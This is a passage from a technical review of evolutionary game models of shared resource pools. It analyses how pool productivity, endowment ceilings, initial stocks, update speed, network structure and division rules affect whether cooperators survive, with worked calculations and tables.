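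At α = 50, one contribution adds enough to the pool to give the whole group full endowments for one round. Suppose three cooperators in a group contribute in the first round, with the pool exactly full, and then everyone in the group defects. The group still receives full endowments for three more rounds. In each of those rounds, cooperators in similarly stocked groups nearby earn 5 less than defectors and are likely to switch. Cooperators die out only if the last of them switches before the reserves run out. Chen and Perc explain the complete takeover by defectors in essentially this way, and observe the same outcome when the initial stock is very large.

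The break-even number therefore predicts where free riding becomes comfortable, but not the exact α at which cooperators go extinct. That threshold also depends on how fast players copy one another and how much the groups have saved. Two groups with the same members can have very different reserves because of their histories.

An intermediate requirement also worked best in the game without a stock. In Szolnoki and Perc's example with groups of 25, a threshold of 2 cooperators left a scattered minority of cooperators, while a threshold of 17 produced a highly cooperative population. At 22, cooperators died out within about 100 steps because almost no group had enough of them at the start. Missing a high requirement does less harm in the refilling game. At α = 10 and b = 10, all five members must cooperate to keep a pool full, but a group with only four cooperators still receives 8 units per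 member, so its contributions are not lost.

### Surviving cooperators, lasting pools and full pools

A population can be well supplied without being cooperative, and some players can be poorly supplied even where cooperators survive. For b = 10, Chen and Perc compared the share of players who cooperate, the share of pools that still hold something, and the share of pools that are full.

At large α, the share of pools above zero was much higher than the share of cooperators, as one would expect when groups overlap and each cooperator contributes to five pools. If 20% of the players cooperated and were evenly spaced, every pool would have exactly one contributor. If the same 20% were scattered at random, about 67% of the pools would have at least one. The endowment that one contributor can support rises with α, from 2 units per member at α = 10 to the maximum of 10 at α = 50.

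Chen and Perc also found pools above zero in a wider region of parameter values than where cooperators survived. According to the equations, pools without cooperators can only be temporary, because defectors drain them without refilling them. Chen and Perc treated a simulation as settled once the average level of cooperation stopped changing, which happens as soon as the last cooperator disappears, so they may have counted pools that defectors were still draining. Alternatively, some cooperators may have survived, but too few to show on the colour maps.

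Keeping the pools full takes a higher α than sustaining full cooperation. With b = 10 and α = 8, a population of only cooperators would have 40 units in every pool once the initial stock was gone, and each player would receive 8 units from each pool instead of 10. For everyone to receive the maximum, α must be at least b/c. But if α is much higher than that, pools stay full even with some defectors in the group, and cooperation begins to erode.

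Between these limits, Chen and Perc found a band of α in which cooperators dominated and the pools could satisfy everyone. They describe the band as "not broad" and report that a higher ceiling widens it. Calculating the return on a fifth contribution gives a similar result. A fully cooperative group has a full pool, and each member still gains from its own contribution, when α is between 10 and 11.25 for b = 10, and between 20 and 23.75 for b = 20. For b = 5, the band has no width. Clustering may shift the actual boundaries, but the band is narrow and widens with b because of the ceiling.

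### Does it help to distribute surpluses quickly?

Chen and Perc conclude from the benefit of a higher ceiling that groups should distribute an abundant resource promptly instead of holding it back. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict cautious use and conservation. But they argue that a stock left in the pool supports defectors long after the local cooperators have disappeared, whereas prompt distribution rewards cooperators for their earlier contributions.

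Whether the advice follows depends on what the ceiling represents. In the model, b limits both how much a player can withdraw and how much it can benefit, because every unit withdrawn counts fully towards its payoff. Raising b therefore relaxes both limits. If the ceiling is a rule, such as a manager's quota, and people would value additional units, the model supports the advice. Without a quota, members would empty the pool every round, and the game would be the ordinary public-goods game with a delay. Cooperators should then do well whenever α is high enough, with no upper limit.

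Chen and Perc, however, intend the ceiling as a limit on what an individual needs, which a manager cannot raise by handing out more. At α = 20, the contributions of four cooperators provide 80 units. If the group's members divided all of it, each would receive 16 units but benefit from only 10. No reserve would build up for future defectors, which would help cooperation in the long run. But the incentive to defect would remain, because a fifth cooperator would still add nothing to anyone's benefit, and a lone defector among cooperators would still earn 5 more than its neighbours.

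Reserves also serve no useful purpose in the model, because it has no droughts, bad harvests or other shocks that a group might save for. The model cannot show whether the value of reserves as insurance would outweigh the harm from attracting free riders, so it is a poor basis for general advice against holding them.

A hard ceiling is a simplification. Chen and Perc expected the overall pattern to hold if benefits levelled off gradually instead, although they thought cooperation might set in later.

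*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, by Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of how gradual saturation affects a game without a stock. Players choose how much to invest, from 0 to 1 unit per game, and successful investment levels spread to neighbouring sites with small random changes. When benefits are proportional to total investment, players end up investing either nothing or the maximum. For groups of five, the switch from nothing to the maximum occurs at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 25/7, or about 3.6.

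In the saturating version, each member's benefit is b[1 − exp(−βτ)], where τ is the group's total investment and β determines how quickly the benefit approaches its upper limit b. Investment now settles at an intermediate level:

x* = ln[(G + 2)bβ/(cG)] / (βG)

With G = 5, b = 10, c = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives a stable investment of about 0.53, so everyone invests roughly half the maximum. Simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice settled close to this level. Doubling β makes each unit of investment more effective and lowers the predicted stable investment to 0.33. Raising b from 10 to 20 instead, with β = 1, increases it to 0.67.

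Both effects have the same direction as in the refilling game, where more effective contributions can weaken cooperation and a higher ceiling strengthens it. But with gradual saturation, greater effectiveness reduces investment without eliminating it. This supports the view that the ceiling alone produces partial free riding, and that the complete loss of cooperators at high α requires a reserve. The comparison is imperfect because Luo and colleagues allow partial investments and use a different rule for spreading strategies. Their game also carries nothing over between rounds, so it can't show whether reserves would still eliminate cooperators if benefits levelled off gradually.

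## Why can a large initial stock eliminate cooperators?

A large initial stock can eliminate cooperators even at a multiplication factor that would otherwise suit them. Defectors prosper on the surplus until no cooperators are left, as they do at very high α, but here the surplus exists before anyone has contributed. Chen and Perc found that cooperators died out when the initial stock, R, exceeded an upper limit, which also appeared on three other networks. A very small initial stock did no harm, provided that α and b were in the range where cooperators can survive.

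### Why a small initial stock is harmless

The initial stock does not affect the first round of imitation, because cooperators earn 5c less than defectors whatever R is. If R is no more than Gb, the members empty their pool in the first round, and the second-round stock is α·n·c. With b = 10, initial stocks of 0, 10 and 50 units therefore all lead to the same second round and the same range of later outcomes.

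Chen and Perc write in their discussion that cooperation also collapses if there is no resource at the start. That doesn't follow from their equations, in which cooperators can contribute c even when they receive nothing.

Above Gb, the initial stock matters. With b = 10, each additional 50 units keeps every pool full for at least one more round, whatever the members do. Contributions can lengthen this period.

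### Draining the pools and losing the cooperators

Cooperators can overtake defectors only once the defectors' pools run low. With b = 10, a group of defectors uses up its stock in one round if R = 50 and in ten if R = 500. The outcome depends on how many cooperators are left by then.

While all pools are full, cooperators almost always copy the defectors they pick, as in the first round, and defectors almost never copy cooperators. A cooperator therefore remains one only if it picks another cooperator. If neighbours were a random sample of the population, this would happen with probability x, the current share of cooperators, and the share would fall from x to about x² each round.

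The next table shows this estimate at α = 10. The average pool gains 50x units a round and loses 50 units a round while it is full.

| Start of round | Share of cooperators while pools are full | Average pool, R = 100 | Average pool, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 25% | 75 | 475 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 37.5 | 437.5 |
| 4 | 0.4% | – | 390.6 |
| 5 | 0.002% | – | 340.8 |
| 10 | 0% | – | 90.8 |
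| 11 | 0% | – | 40.8 |
| 12 | 0% | – | 0 |

With R = 100, the average pool is no longer full in the third round, when about 6% of the players still cooperate. From then on, incomes depend on who a player's neighbours are, and the squaring rule no longer applies. The remaining cooperators have a chance to recover, because at α = 10 even a lone cooperator among defectors earns slightly more than the defectors once the pools have adjusted.

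With R = 500, the average pool stays full for ten rounds. In a population of 10,000, an estimated 39 cooperators remain after three rounds and fewer than one after four. Before disappearing, the cooperators add a total of about 41 units to the average pool, less than a group consumes in one round.

### How much clustering helps

The real decline is slower, because cooperators that survive the first round tend to have cooperating neighbours. The effect can be calculated exactly for the first few rounds if cooperators always copy the defectors they pick. A player still cooperates after two rounds only if four players started as cooperators: the player itself, the neighbour it picked in the second round, and the neighbours that each of those two picked in the first. If these were always four different players, the probability would be 1/16, or 6.3%. But sometimes the player and its second-round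 neighbour were already linked in the first round, because one picked the other or both did, which leaves only three or two different players. Averaging over all the choices on the square lattice gives 25/256, or 9.8%.

The same calculation for three rounds gives 2.9%, about seven times the 0.4% in the table. These figures hold for any α if the initial stock can keep every pool full for that many rounds. With b = 10, this requires at least 100 units for two rounds and 150 for three.

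Compact blocks of cooperators last longest because the players inside cannot copy a defector until the edge has receded to them. But even a large block is not safe when R = 500. At α = 10, the pools inside the block stay at 500 units. A cooperator at the edge that turns defector keeps its share of pools that have lost little of their stock, so defectors advancing into the block keep reaching fresh reserves. With R = 50, the pools they reach fall below the full level after one round.

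### What happens when players switch more slowly

If cooperators disappear because they switch before the pools run down, slower switching should save them. Chen and Perc tested this by giving each player a probability d of reconsidering its strategy in each round, while the pools still changed every round. With b = 10, R = 500 and several intermediate values of α, the final share of cooperators declined slowly as d increased, then dropped steeply to zero beyond a critical value.

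With a probability d of reconsidering, the random-neighbour estimate becomes x − d·x(1 − x) after each round. For R = 500 and α = 10, it gives the following shares of cooperators when the average pool first falls below 50 units:

| Probability of reconsidering, d | Round in which the average pool is no longer full | Cooperators left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 11 | none |

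At d = 0.5, about 9 players in 10,000 would still be cooperating. Clustering would raise these numbers, so the estimate can't be used to find the critical value of d, but it suggests why the final share of cooperators drops so abruptly. A few surviving cooperators can multiply again once the pools run low, so the final level of cooperation may be high even after a near-extinction, but it is zero if there are no cooperators left to copy.

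Slower switching also helped cooperators when R was only 10 and α was relatively low, which complicates the test. But at slightly higher α, slower switching made no difference with R = 10, whereas with R = 500 Chen and Perc report the collapse at every intermediate α they show.

Chen and Perc also replaced imitation with a birth–death rule, under which one player reproduces at each step and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A player's chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(wP), where P is its payoff and w, set at 0.5, is the strength of selection. All the pools update at every step, but at most one player changes strategy. There was still an upper limit on R, but it was much higher. They attribute this to the stocks now changing faster than the strategies.

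A group of defectors can use up a stock of 500 units much faster than defectors can replace all the cooperators. These runs used a lattice of 20 × 20 players, so a half-and-half start has about 200 cooperators, and losing them all takes at least that many steps. The group uses up its 500 units in ten steps, during which no more than ten of the 400 players can have changed. To provide full endowments for 200 steps, the group would need an initial stock of 10,000.

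But the birth–death rule also weakens selection. Under this rule, a payoff advantage of 5 makes a defector about 12 times as likely as a cooperator to reproduce. Under the imitation rule, the same advantage makes a cooperator facing a defector about 22,000 times as likely to switch as the defector is. The change in speed and the weaker selection both favour the survival of cooperators, and the birth–death runs do not separate their effects. The delayed-updating runs are better evidence for the effect of speed because they leave the imitation rule unchanged.

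The relative speed of strategy and resource change also matters in some other models. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, analysed well-mixed populations whose behaviour changes a renewable or decaying resource. For certain payoffs, their models cycle persistently if the environment responds slowly enough relative to strategy change. A faster response allows a stable mixture of strategies instead.

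Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, review a public-goods game in which the multiplication factor for cooperators adjusts to the payoffs of the two strategies. Cooperation lasts only if this adjustment is fast enough. For example, suppose groups have four members, the factor is fixed at 1.5 for defectors and can vary between 1.5 and 3.5 for cooperators, and the feedback weights both strategies' total payoffs equally. By the published formula, the population can then settle at half cooperators only if the factor adjusts more than 0.6 times as fast as strategies change. In a model by Weitz and colleagues, which Wang and Fu also describe, the adjustment speed does not affect the type of outcome.

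### Where the explanation fits less well

The speed argument implies that the largest initial stock cooperators can survive should rise in proportion to the endowment ceiling, b. While pools are full, the ceiling does not change the cooperators' disadvantage, so they disappear at the same rate whatever its value. But a group of defectors consumes Gb units a round, so doubling b halves the time its stock lasts. If cooperators could withstand three rounds of full pools, the limit on R would be about 75 at b = 5, 150 at b = 10 and 300 at b = 20.

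Counting contributions makes the expected effect stronger. At α = 10 and with three cooperators, doubling b from 10 to 20 increases a full pool's loss from 20 units a round to 70.

Chen and Perc found that the maximum R rose only slightly as b increased. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate, and the assumption about random neighbours is not the only possible explanation. Even without that assumption, any initial stock up to Gb has the same effect as none, and this harmless range grows from 25 units at b = 5 to 100 at b = 20. The actual limit could still rise only slightly if it was already well above 100 at b = 5. Chen and Perc give no numerical limits in their text, so the size of the discrepancy is unclear.

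The limit may also depend on population size, since some cooperators in a larger population are more likely to survive until the pools run down. Chen and Perc did not test this, because they compared population sizes only at R = 10, where there is no surplus to run down.

### Why the stock runs out in the end

A large initial stock keeps a population rich only temporarily. In the estimate for R = 500, the cooperators are gone after four rounds, but the average pool provides full endowments through the tenth. The players who could have maintained the pool therefore disappear before anyone's income falls. In the eleventh round, each member receives about 8 units from the average pool, and nothing in later rounds.

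By then, an average player has earned about 107 units, net of contributions, from each of its pools. In a group of five cooperators whose pool starts with only 50 units, each member earns 9 a round and passes that total in the twelfth round, with the pool still full.

The imitation rule makes the collapse permanent, since players can copy only strategies that a neighbour is using. Even if a player switched to cooperation by chance, it would probably soon switch back. In a region of empty pools, it would contribute 5 units in its first round and receive nothing, while its defecting neighbours would earn 0. It would almost certainly copy one of them before it could benefit from its own contributions.

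*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2024) describes a model in which cooperation can recover from a similar collapse. Each site on a square lattice has a resource level between 0 and 1, which cooperators raise and defectors lower. Defectors take over almost the whole lattice before the resource has fallen much, as they do in the refilling game when R is large. But here players decide by comparing their current payoff with what they would earn by switching. The advantage of cooperating is g/4 − 2n, where g is the number of cooperating neighbours and n is the player's resource level. When n is high, defecting gives the higher payoff even with four cooperating neighbours. When n reaches zero, a player surrounded by defectors is indifferent and chooses at random, so cooperation can return even with no cooperator nearby to copy.

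The result is a repeating cycle of depletion and recovery. If the resource responds to behaviour fast enough, the population instead settles into a steady state with clusters of both strategies. For example, when cooperators restore the resource at twice the rate at which defectors deplete it, the population cycles at an update rate of 0.005 but reaches a steady state at a rate of 0.016. The starting resource level and the initial share of cooperators have no significant effect on these results. The model lets players return to cooperation. It also caps the resource at 1, so no site can start with a surplus like the one R = 500 provides.

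The harm done by a large initial stock also differs from the effect of a permanently generous supply. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) models a well-mixed population in which every individual receives resources at the same steady rate and defectors attack others to steal theirs. A defector that attacks loses its own unit of resource with a certain probability. When that probability is one half, cooperators survive only if the attack rate is more than 7.58 times the supply rate. With a more abundant supply, only defectors remain, whatever the starting mixture. Scarcity helps cooperators because fewer defectors have the resources they need to attack.

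Chen and Perc cite this work to support their conclusion that cooperation is more likely when resources are scarce at the start. The work supports a broader link between abundance and defection but has no equivalent of their limit on R, because its outcome doesn't depend on the initial conditions. *Spatiotemporal evolution of cooperation* describes a closer parallel, a model with a growing resource in which a smaller initial stock favours lasting cooperation. In the refilling game, the surplus eventually vanishes, but two populations with the same α and b can end up with full or empty pools, depending on whether any cooperators were left when the initial stock ran down.

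## How far do the results depend on who shares a pool and how it is divided?

In the refilling game, a cooperator can earn more than a neighbouring defector only through pools the two do not share. The network determines the number of these pools, and the division rule determines how much each member takes from them. Chen and Perc tested variations of both in their paper's supplement.

### Other networks

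They repeated the simulations on three other networks, with 10,000 players, b = 10 and K = 0.5:

- a ring, where each player belongs to five pools and has four neighbours, two on each side
- a square lattice on which diagonal players also count as neighbours, so that groups have nine members and each player belongs to nine pools
- a random network, where each player forms a group with four others chosen from the whole population and collects only from that group

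On all three, cooperators did best at intermediate values of α and died out when the initial stock was too large. Chen and Perc give no numerical limits in their text, so the runs confirm this general pattern but not the values of α and initial stock at which it occurs.

The payoffs suggest that the position does shift. A cooperator can lead a neighbouring defector by at most b for each pool they do not share, minus c for each pool the cooperator contributes to. The table gives this limit for b = 10 and c = 1. Its last column gives a cooperator's lead over a single defector in an otherwise cooperative population at α = 10, once the pools have adjusted.

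| Network and type of neighbour | Pools of the cooperator that the defector does not share | Largest possible lead | Lead over a lone defector, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lattice | 3 of 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Ring, next player | 1 of 5 | 5 | −3 |
| Ring, two places away | 2 of 5 | 15 | −1 |
| Groups of nine, side neighbour | 3 of 9 | 21 | −5.7 |
| Groups of nine, diagonal neighbour | 5 of 9 | 41 | −3.4 |

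On the standard lattice, a lone defector earns slightly less than its neighbours at α = 10. On the ring and in groups of nine, it earns more than its neighbours, so defectors should be harder to remove there. Cooperators can still spread in groups of nine, because along a straight frontier they earn 21 more than the defectors.

A fully cooperative group of any size can keep its pool full when α is at least b/c, but members of larger groups get less back from what they contribute. Each unit contributed to a scarce pool returns α/9 units to the contributor in a group of nine, compared with α/5 in a group of five. If a group has no reserve and everyone else contributes, the last member gains by contributing when α is between 5 and 11.25 in a group of five, but only between 9 and 10.1 in a group of nine. In the ordinary game, Flores and colleagues found that better-connected lattices need a higher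 multiplication factor for cooperation, but have more cooperators at the same ratio of factor to group size. Clustering may therefore partly offset the lower return in larger groups in the refilling game too.

Cooperators survived even on the random network, where they have no territory to occupy because a player's partners can come from anywhere in the population. If the groups stay fixed, as the word "network" implies, lasting membership of separate pools is enough to sustain cooperation without compact spatial clusters.

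### Population size and noise

Chen and Perc varied population size at b = 10, R = 10 and α = 10 and found that it affected only how long the simulations took to settle.

On a standard lattice of 10,000 players, a well-chosen α led to full cooperation at every noise level from K = 0.01 to K = 100. At K = 100, players hardly respond to payoffs. A defector whose payoff is 17 units below a cooperator's, as at the straight frontier, copies the cooperator with a probability of only 0.54. This slight bias was still enough to produce full cooperation when it consistently favoured cooperators.

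Other values of α gave different results. At a relatively low α, the share of cooperators rose slowly with K, reached a peak and then fell steeply to zero. At a much higher α, it fell slightly as K rose. The peak at low α is unexpected because Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators in the ordinary game with groups of five always did best at the lowest noise.

The first round may explain this. In that round, the share of cooperators falls from one half to about one quarter at K = 0.5, but only to about 38% at K = 5. Some noise may therefore protect cooperators while the pools are still equal, but too much may prevent them from benefiting once the pools differ.

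### One pool for the whole population

If all players draw on a single pool, everyone receives the same endowment, a, so a defector earns a and a cooperator earns a − c. The values of α, b and R affect the size of a but not the difference between the two payoffs. Cooperators have no separate pools through which to recover their costs.

With c = 1 and K = 0.5, a cooperator compared with a defector copies the defector with probability 0.88, and a defector compared with a cooperator copies the cooperator with probability 0.12. If half the players cooperate at the start, the expected share of cooperators falls to 31% after one round, 15% after two and 5% after three. After eight rounds, a population of 10,000 would have fewer than one cooperator on average. The decline is the same however full the pool is.

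Many small pools would not help if players moved to a new random group every round. Flores and colleagues found that, in the ordinary game, cooperators survive such reshuffling when r is greater than G, because part of each contribution returns immediately to the contributor. Reshuffling is more damaging in the refilling game because a contribution produces a benefit only in the next round, when the contributor has left and others receive it. Cooperators and defectors can then expect equal endowments, so cooperators earn c less per pool than defectors at any value of α.

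Chen and Perc warned that mixing would break up clusters and "may change the results in favour of non-cooperation", though they did not report a well-mixed simulation. They considered the warning especially relevant to people, who move within and between groups. Their equations support the stronger conclusion that cooperators cannot last if everyone shares one pool equally.

The results of other models in which behaviour changes the environment also depend on who shares it. *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2018) studied a game between pairs in which a high local share of cooperators raises both the reward for mutual cooperation and the gain from exploiting a cooperator. In a well-mixed population, both rise by the same factor, so defectors still earn more than cooperators and the feedback does not change the outcome. On a square lattice,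 a random network and a network with a few highly connected players, strong feedback allowed cooperators to survive temptations to defect that would otherwise have eliminated them. Their neighbourhoods became richer than those of defectors, just as cooperators' pools do in the refilling game.

Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) review several such models in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*. When players interact locally but share one environment, network structure promotes cooperation only under certain conditions, such as when each player has few enough neighbours. Studies of models with separate local environments often report more cooperation, although some do not. In Betz and colleagues' own model, each pair of neighbours has an environment that is either rich, which favours defection, or depleted, which favours cooperation. If everyone interacts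 with everyone, the population can cycle, or can end up entirely cooperative or entirely defecting depending on its initial state. Sparse networks can instead produce a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

### Coexistence in a well-mixed population

Limited resources can nevertheless sustain cooperators in populations without neighbourhoods. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations mediated by limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) shows this with a model in which individuals hold resources privately. The environment supplies everyone at the same average rate. An individual whose resources exceed a set amount splits into two, each with half of them, and individuals die at random.

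Defectors attack others to take their resources, and cooperators never attack. A defector uses E_c of its own resources in each attack and takes up to E_r, which is larger. A victim that holds less than E_r loses everything it has. If victims always had enough to steal, defectors would gain more than they used and would take over.

But when defectors become common, they impoverish the cooperators, and the average amount stolen falls. Once it drops below the cost of an attack, defectors reproduce more slowly than cooperators and their share declines. If deaths are rare compared with attacks, the two strategies balance when the average theft just covers E_c. Requejo and Camacho estimate the share of cooperators at that point as

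ρ = E_c / (E_r − E_r²/2E_s)

where E_s is the amount at which an individual splits. With E_c = 300, E_r = 700 and E_s = 1,000, the formula gives 66% cooperators. The simulation settled at 54%, and Requejo and Camacho attribute such gaps to their simplifying assumption that the average theft rises in proportion to the share of cooperators.

The final mixture of strategies did not depend on the starting numbers, as long as neither strategy died out by chance. When Requejo and Camacho cut the total supply to one fifth, the population shrank to about one fifth, but the share of cooperators hardly changed. In their later scarcity model, the population size is constant, so a lower supply leaves less for each individual and can change which strategies survive.

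These results are consistent with the argument about a single shared pool. In Requejo and Camacho's model, defecting is costly, and defectors gain less from it as resources run low. In the refilling game, cooperating is costly, and a defector saves the same c whether its pool is full or empty. Scarcity can therefore reduce everyone's endowment to zero without making defection less attractive within the group. Scarcity can favour cooperators in one common pool only if something gives them a larger share of a low stock than defectors get.

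### First claim for cooperators

Chen and Perc tested a rule of this kind, which they based on research on yeast. When a pool is scarce, its cooperators have first claim with probability p. If n of the G members cooperate, the endowments are then:

- if nb ≤ R_i(t) < Gb, each cooperator receives b and each defector receives (R_i(t) − nb)/(G − n)
- if R_i(t) < nb, each cooperator receives R_i(t)/n and each defector receives nothing

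With probability 1 − p, the members divide the pool equally as before. A full pool needs no priority rule, because everyone receives b.

In the earlier example, a group of five has three cooperators, α = 10, b = 10 and a pool that has settled at 30 units. Under equal division, a cooperator nets 5 and a defector 6. If the cooperators have first claim, each draws 10 and nets 9, while the defectors get nothing. On average, a cooperator earns 5 + 4p and a defector earns 6 − 6p, so cooperators earn more if p exceeds 0.1.

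The same threshold applies with any number of cooperators. As long as α is no greater than b/c, a scarce pool that has settled contains α·n·c units, and first claim gives each cooperator α·c. A cooperator receives p·α·c more on average than a defector in the same group but contributes c, so it does better whenever p is greater than 1/α. If priority is guaranteed, α need only exceed 1. Under equal division, a cooperator never does better than a defector in its group, whatever the value of α.

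In simulations with b = 10, K = 0.5, R = 10 and 10,000 players, a higher p led to more cooperation, but an intermediate α was still best. At high α, most pools are full, so the priority rule rarely applies and defectors save c without losing any income.

Giving cooperators first claim should also change the outcome in a single common pool, which Chen and Perc did not simulate. At α = 10, any p above 0.1 would favour cooperators once the stock was scarce, if some had survived until then. At α = 20 with guaranteed priority, the formulas give equal payoffs when 47% of the players cooperate. The pool then holds about 9.5 units per player, of which cooperators draw 10 each and contribute 1, leaving about 9 for each defector. If fewer players cooperated, less would be left over and defectors would earn less, while more cooperators would give defectors the advantage. This balance is close to the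 one in Requejo and Camacho's model, where defectors' income also falls when they become too common.

### Equal and proportional division

If α is no greater than b/c, guaranteed first claim amounts to dividing a scarce pool in proportion to contributions, because cooperators all contribute the same amount and get equal shares, while defectors get nothing. Oin and colleagues compared proportional and equal division in their network common-pool game. Researchers have also tried both rules with groups of people.

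The standard simulations have 50 players with an average of four neighbours each. Each player starts with 20 units of its own. A player with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to cooperate, and a cooperator contributes those 5 units plus half of whatever else it holds. In the first round it therefore contributes 12.5 units, or 2.5 to each of its five pools.

Each pool grows by 50% and then pays out everything in the same round. Its size after growth is capped at 50 × (number of cooperators) × (share of members who cooperate). For a pool of five members, the cap is 250 units if all cooperate, 90 if three do and 10 if only one does. Each round, every player also uses up one unit per neighbour, plus 5% of whatever it holds beyond that amount. Players copy neighbours by the usual imitation rule, comparing what they received from the pools minus what they contributed.

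For a player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate in each of its groups on average, the expected payoffs in the first round are:

| Rule of division | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.25 | 7.5 |
| Proportional | 6.25 | 0 |

These figures, which follow from the published equations, assume that two of the other four members of each pool cooperate.

Under equal division, cooperation and average wealth fell to nearly zero on all four types of network that Oin and colleagues tested. Free riding caused this collapse, even though the pools were productive enough to support the players. If every player had four neighbours and cooperated from the start, each would receive 18.75 units in the first round, contribute 12.5 and consume 4.8, so holdings would rise from 20 to 21.45. Wealth would keep growing until it reached about 443 units per player.

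Proportional division raised cooperation quickly during the first ten rounds, but cooperation then stayed at only about 0.5. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one player has nearly everything, reached about 0.65. In a further 20,000-round test on newly generated networks, cooperation declined over time.

The minimum holding explains why cooperation does not spread to everyone even though contributors earn more. Under proportional division, a defector receives nothing and continues to consume. If it has four neighbours and starts with 20 units, it has 15.2 after one round, then 10.6, 6.3 and 2.2. It then holds less than the minimum contribution of 5 units, so it cannot start cooperating and has no way to earn. Oin and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Meanwhile, those who continue to cooperate grow richer.

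### Mixed rules

Oin and colleagues used a learning algorithm to search for a better rule, adjusting each pool's payments by trial and error to increase average wealth. They then approximated the learned rule with simple mixtures of equal division, proportional division and payments reserved for the player at the centre of the pool.

Their first mixture depends only on the average wealth of the pool's members. In the poorest groups, where the average is below about 17 units, it divides 55% of the pool in proportion to contributions and 40% equally, and gives the remaining 4% or so to the central player. In somewhat wealthier groups, it divides 95–99% in proportion to contributions. The equal portion gives poor players a chance to stay above the minimum holding, while the proportional portion preserves the reward for contributing. This rule worked well when every player had the same number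 of neighbours, but less well on other networks.

The second mixture also depends on how many neighbours the central player has. Oin and colleagues fitted it to a network with a few highly connected players and many with two or three neighbours. In pools centred on players with two neighbours, it reserves up to 47% for the central player at one intermediate level of wealth. In pools centred on players with three to six neighbours, it divides at least 92% proportionally. In pools centred on the best-connected players, it divides up to 32% equally.

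This rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network over 20,000 rounds. On networks with a few highly connected players, the Gini coefficient was about 0.28, the same as in a simulation where Oin and colleagues made everyone cooperate and divided every pool equally. Some inequality remains even in that simulation because well-connected players draw from more pools.

Poorly connected players raise a different concern in a model without a poverty trap. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (Li, Wu and Su, 2025) studies repeated public-goods games in which every player has a fixed income per round. It works out when it is rational for everyone to contribute everything, given that the others will stop contributing if anyone defects. In a single group of five with equal incomes and r = 3, its formula requires a probability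 of at least 1/6 that the game continues after each round. If one player's income doubles, that player will contribute only if the probability is at least 1/3.

A player with a large income and few groups has the most to gain by withholding and the least to lose when others stop cooperating. Li and colleagues therefore find that equal incomes work well when players are similarly connected, but can undermine full cooperation when some players have more connections than others. The learned rule of Oin and colleagues, by contrast, gave poorly connected players more than an equal share. Their players imitate others without looking ahead and need a minimum holding to cooperate, so keeping them solvent matters more than removing a temptation to withhold.

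### Why equal division fails in one model and can work in the other

Under equal division at α = 10, cooperators flourish in Chen and Perc's model but disappear in that of Oin and colleagues, most likely because the second model's pool is less productive. A pool that grows by 50% has a multiplication factor of 1.5. Cooperators in the ordinary lattice game need a factor of 3.74 to survive, which Perc and colleagues treat as the boundary between harsh and lenient conditions. Even along a straight frontier, cooperators need a factor above 2.27, so at 1.5 they would fall behind.

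They would do no better in the refilling game. At α = 1.5, a pool that starts with 50 units or less cannot hold more than 7.5 after the first round, and a cooperator at a straight frontier earns 1.7 less than the defector facing it. The two studies are therefore consistent on equal division at the same productivity.

Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because its ratio to the contribution is similar in both studies. Oin and colleagues use a noise level of 1 and a first contribution of 2.5 units per pool, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio in Chen and Perc's main simulations is 0.5.

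The minimum holding cannot have started the collapse, because every player with four neighbours begins with 20 units and needs only 5 to cooperate. Defectors already earn more than cooperators in the first round. The minimum makes recovery harder later, when players are poor. Chen and Perc's cooperators face no such minimum.

The two games also differ in where wealth accumulates. In the refilling game, it stays in the local pool, so players surrounded by cooperators have better prospects than those surrounded by defectors. In the game of Oin and colleagues, each pool pays out completely, and a defector keeps its private wealth even after its neighbours stop contributing. This difference probably matters less than the multiplication factor, because imitation depends on current payoffs and not on accumulated wealth.

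A direct test would be to raise the factor in the game of Oin and colleagues from 1.5 to 10 while keeping equal division and the minimum holding. The cap on pools would also have to rise, because the current cap would limit a pool of five with one cooperator to 10 units in the first round, even though the cooperator's contribution would have grown to 25.

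## What changes when the resource also grows back by itself?

In the refilling game, the stock and the cooperators either both survived or both disappeared. With natural regrowth, the stock can survive after the last cooperator has gone, and it can also run out even though everyone cooperates.

Most models of such resources assume a well-mixed population with one shared stock, where cooperators die out without support, as the review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) notes. To prevent this, modellers add fines, rewards or payoffs that change with the state of the resource.

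### Logistic growth under a constant harvest

The usual description of regrowth is the logistic equation. If y is the stock, ρ its growth rate and M the carrying capacity, which is the largest stock the environment can support, then

dy/dt = ρ·y·(1 − y/M)

A small stock grows by nearly a fraction ρ per unit of time. This fraction falls as the stock fills up and reaches zero at the carrying capacity M. Total growth is greatest at M/2, where it equals ρM/4 per unit of time. An empty stock stays empty because there is nothing left to grow.

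Suppose the users together take a constant share h of the stock y per unit of time. *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a harvest of this kind, h·y, from the logistic equation. The stock then settles at M(1 − h/ρ) if h is less than ρ, and at zero otherwise.

The table shows how a stock changes when it starts at its carrying capacity of 1,000 units and users harvest half of it every round. Both growth and harvest depend on the stock at the start of the round.

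| Start of round | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 325 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | 228 | 344 | 500 |
| 5 | 167 | 307 | 500 |
| 10 | 45 | 225 | 500 |
| Long run | 0 | 167 | 500 |

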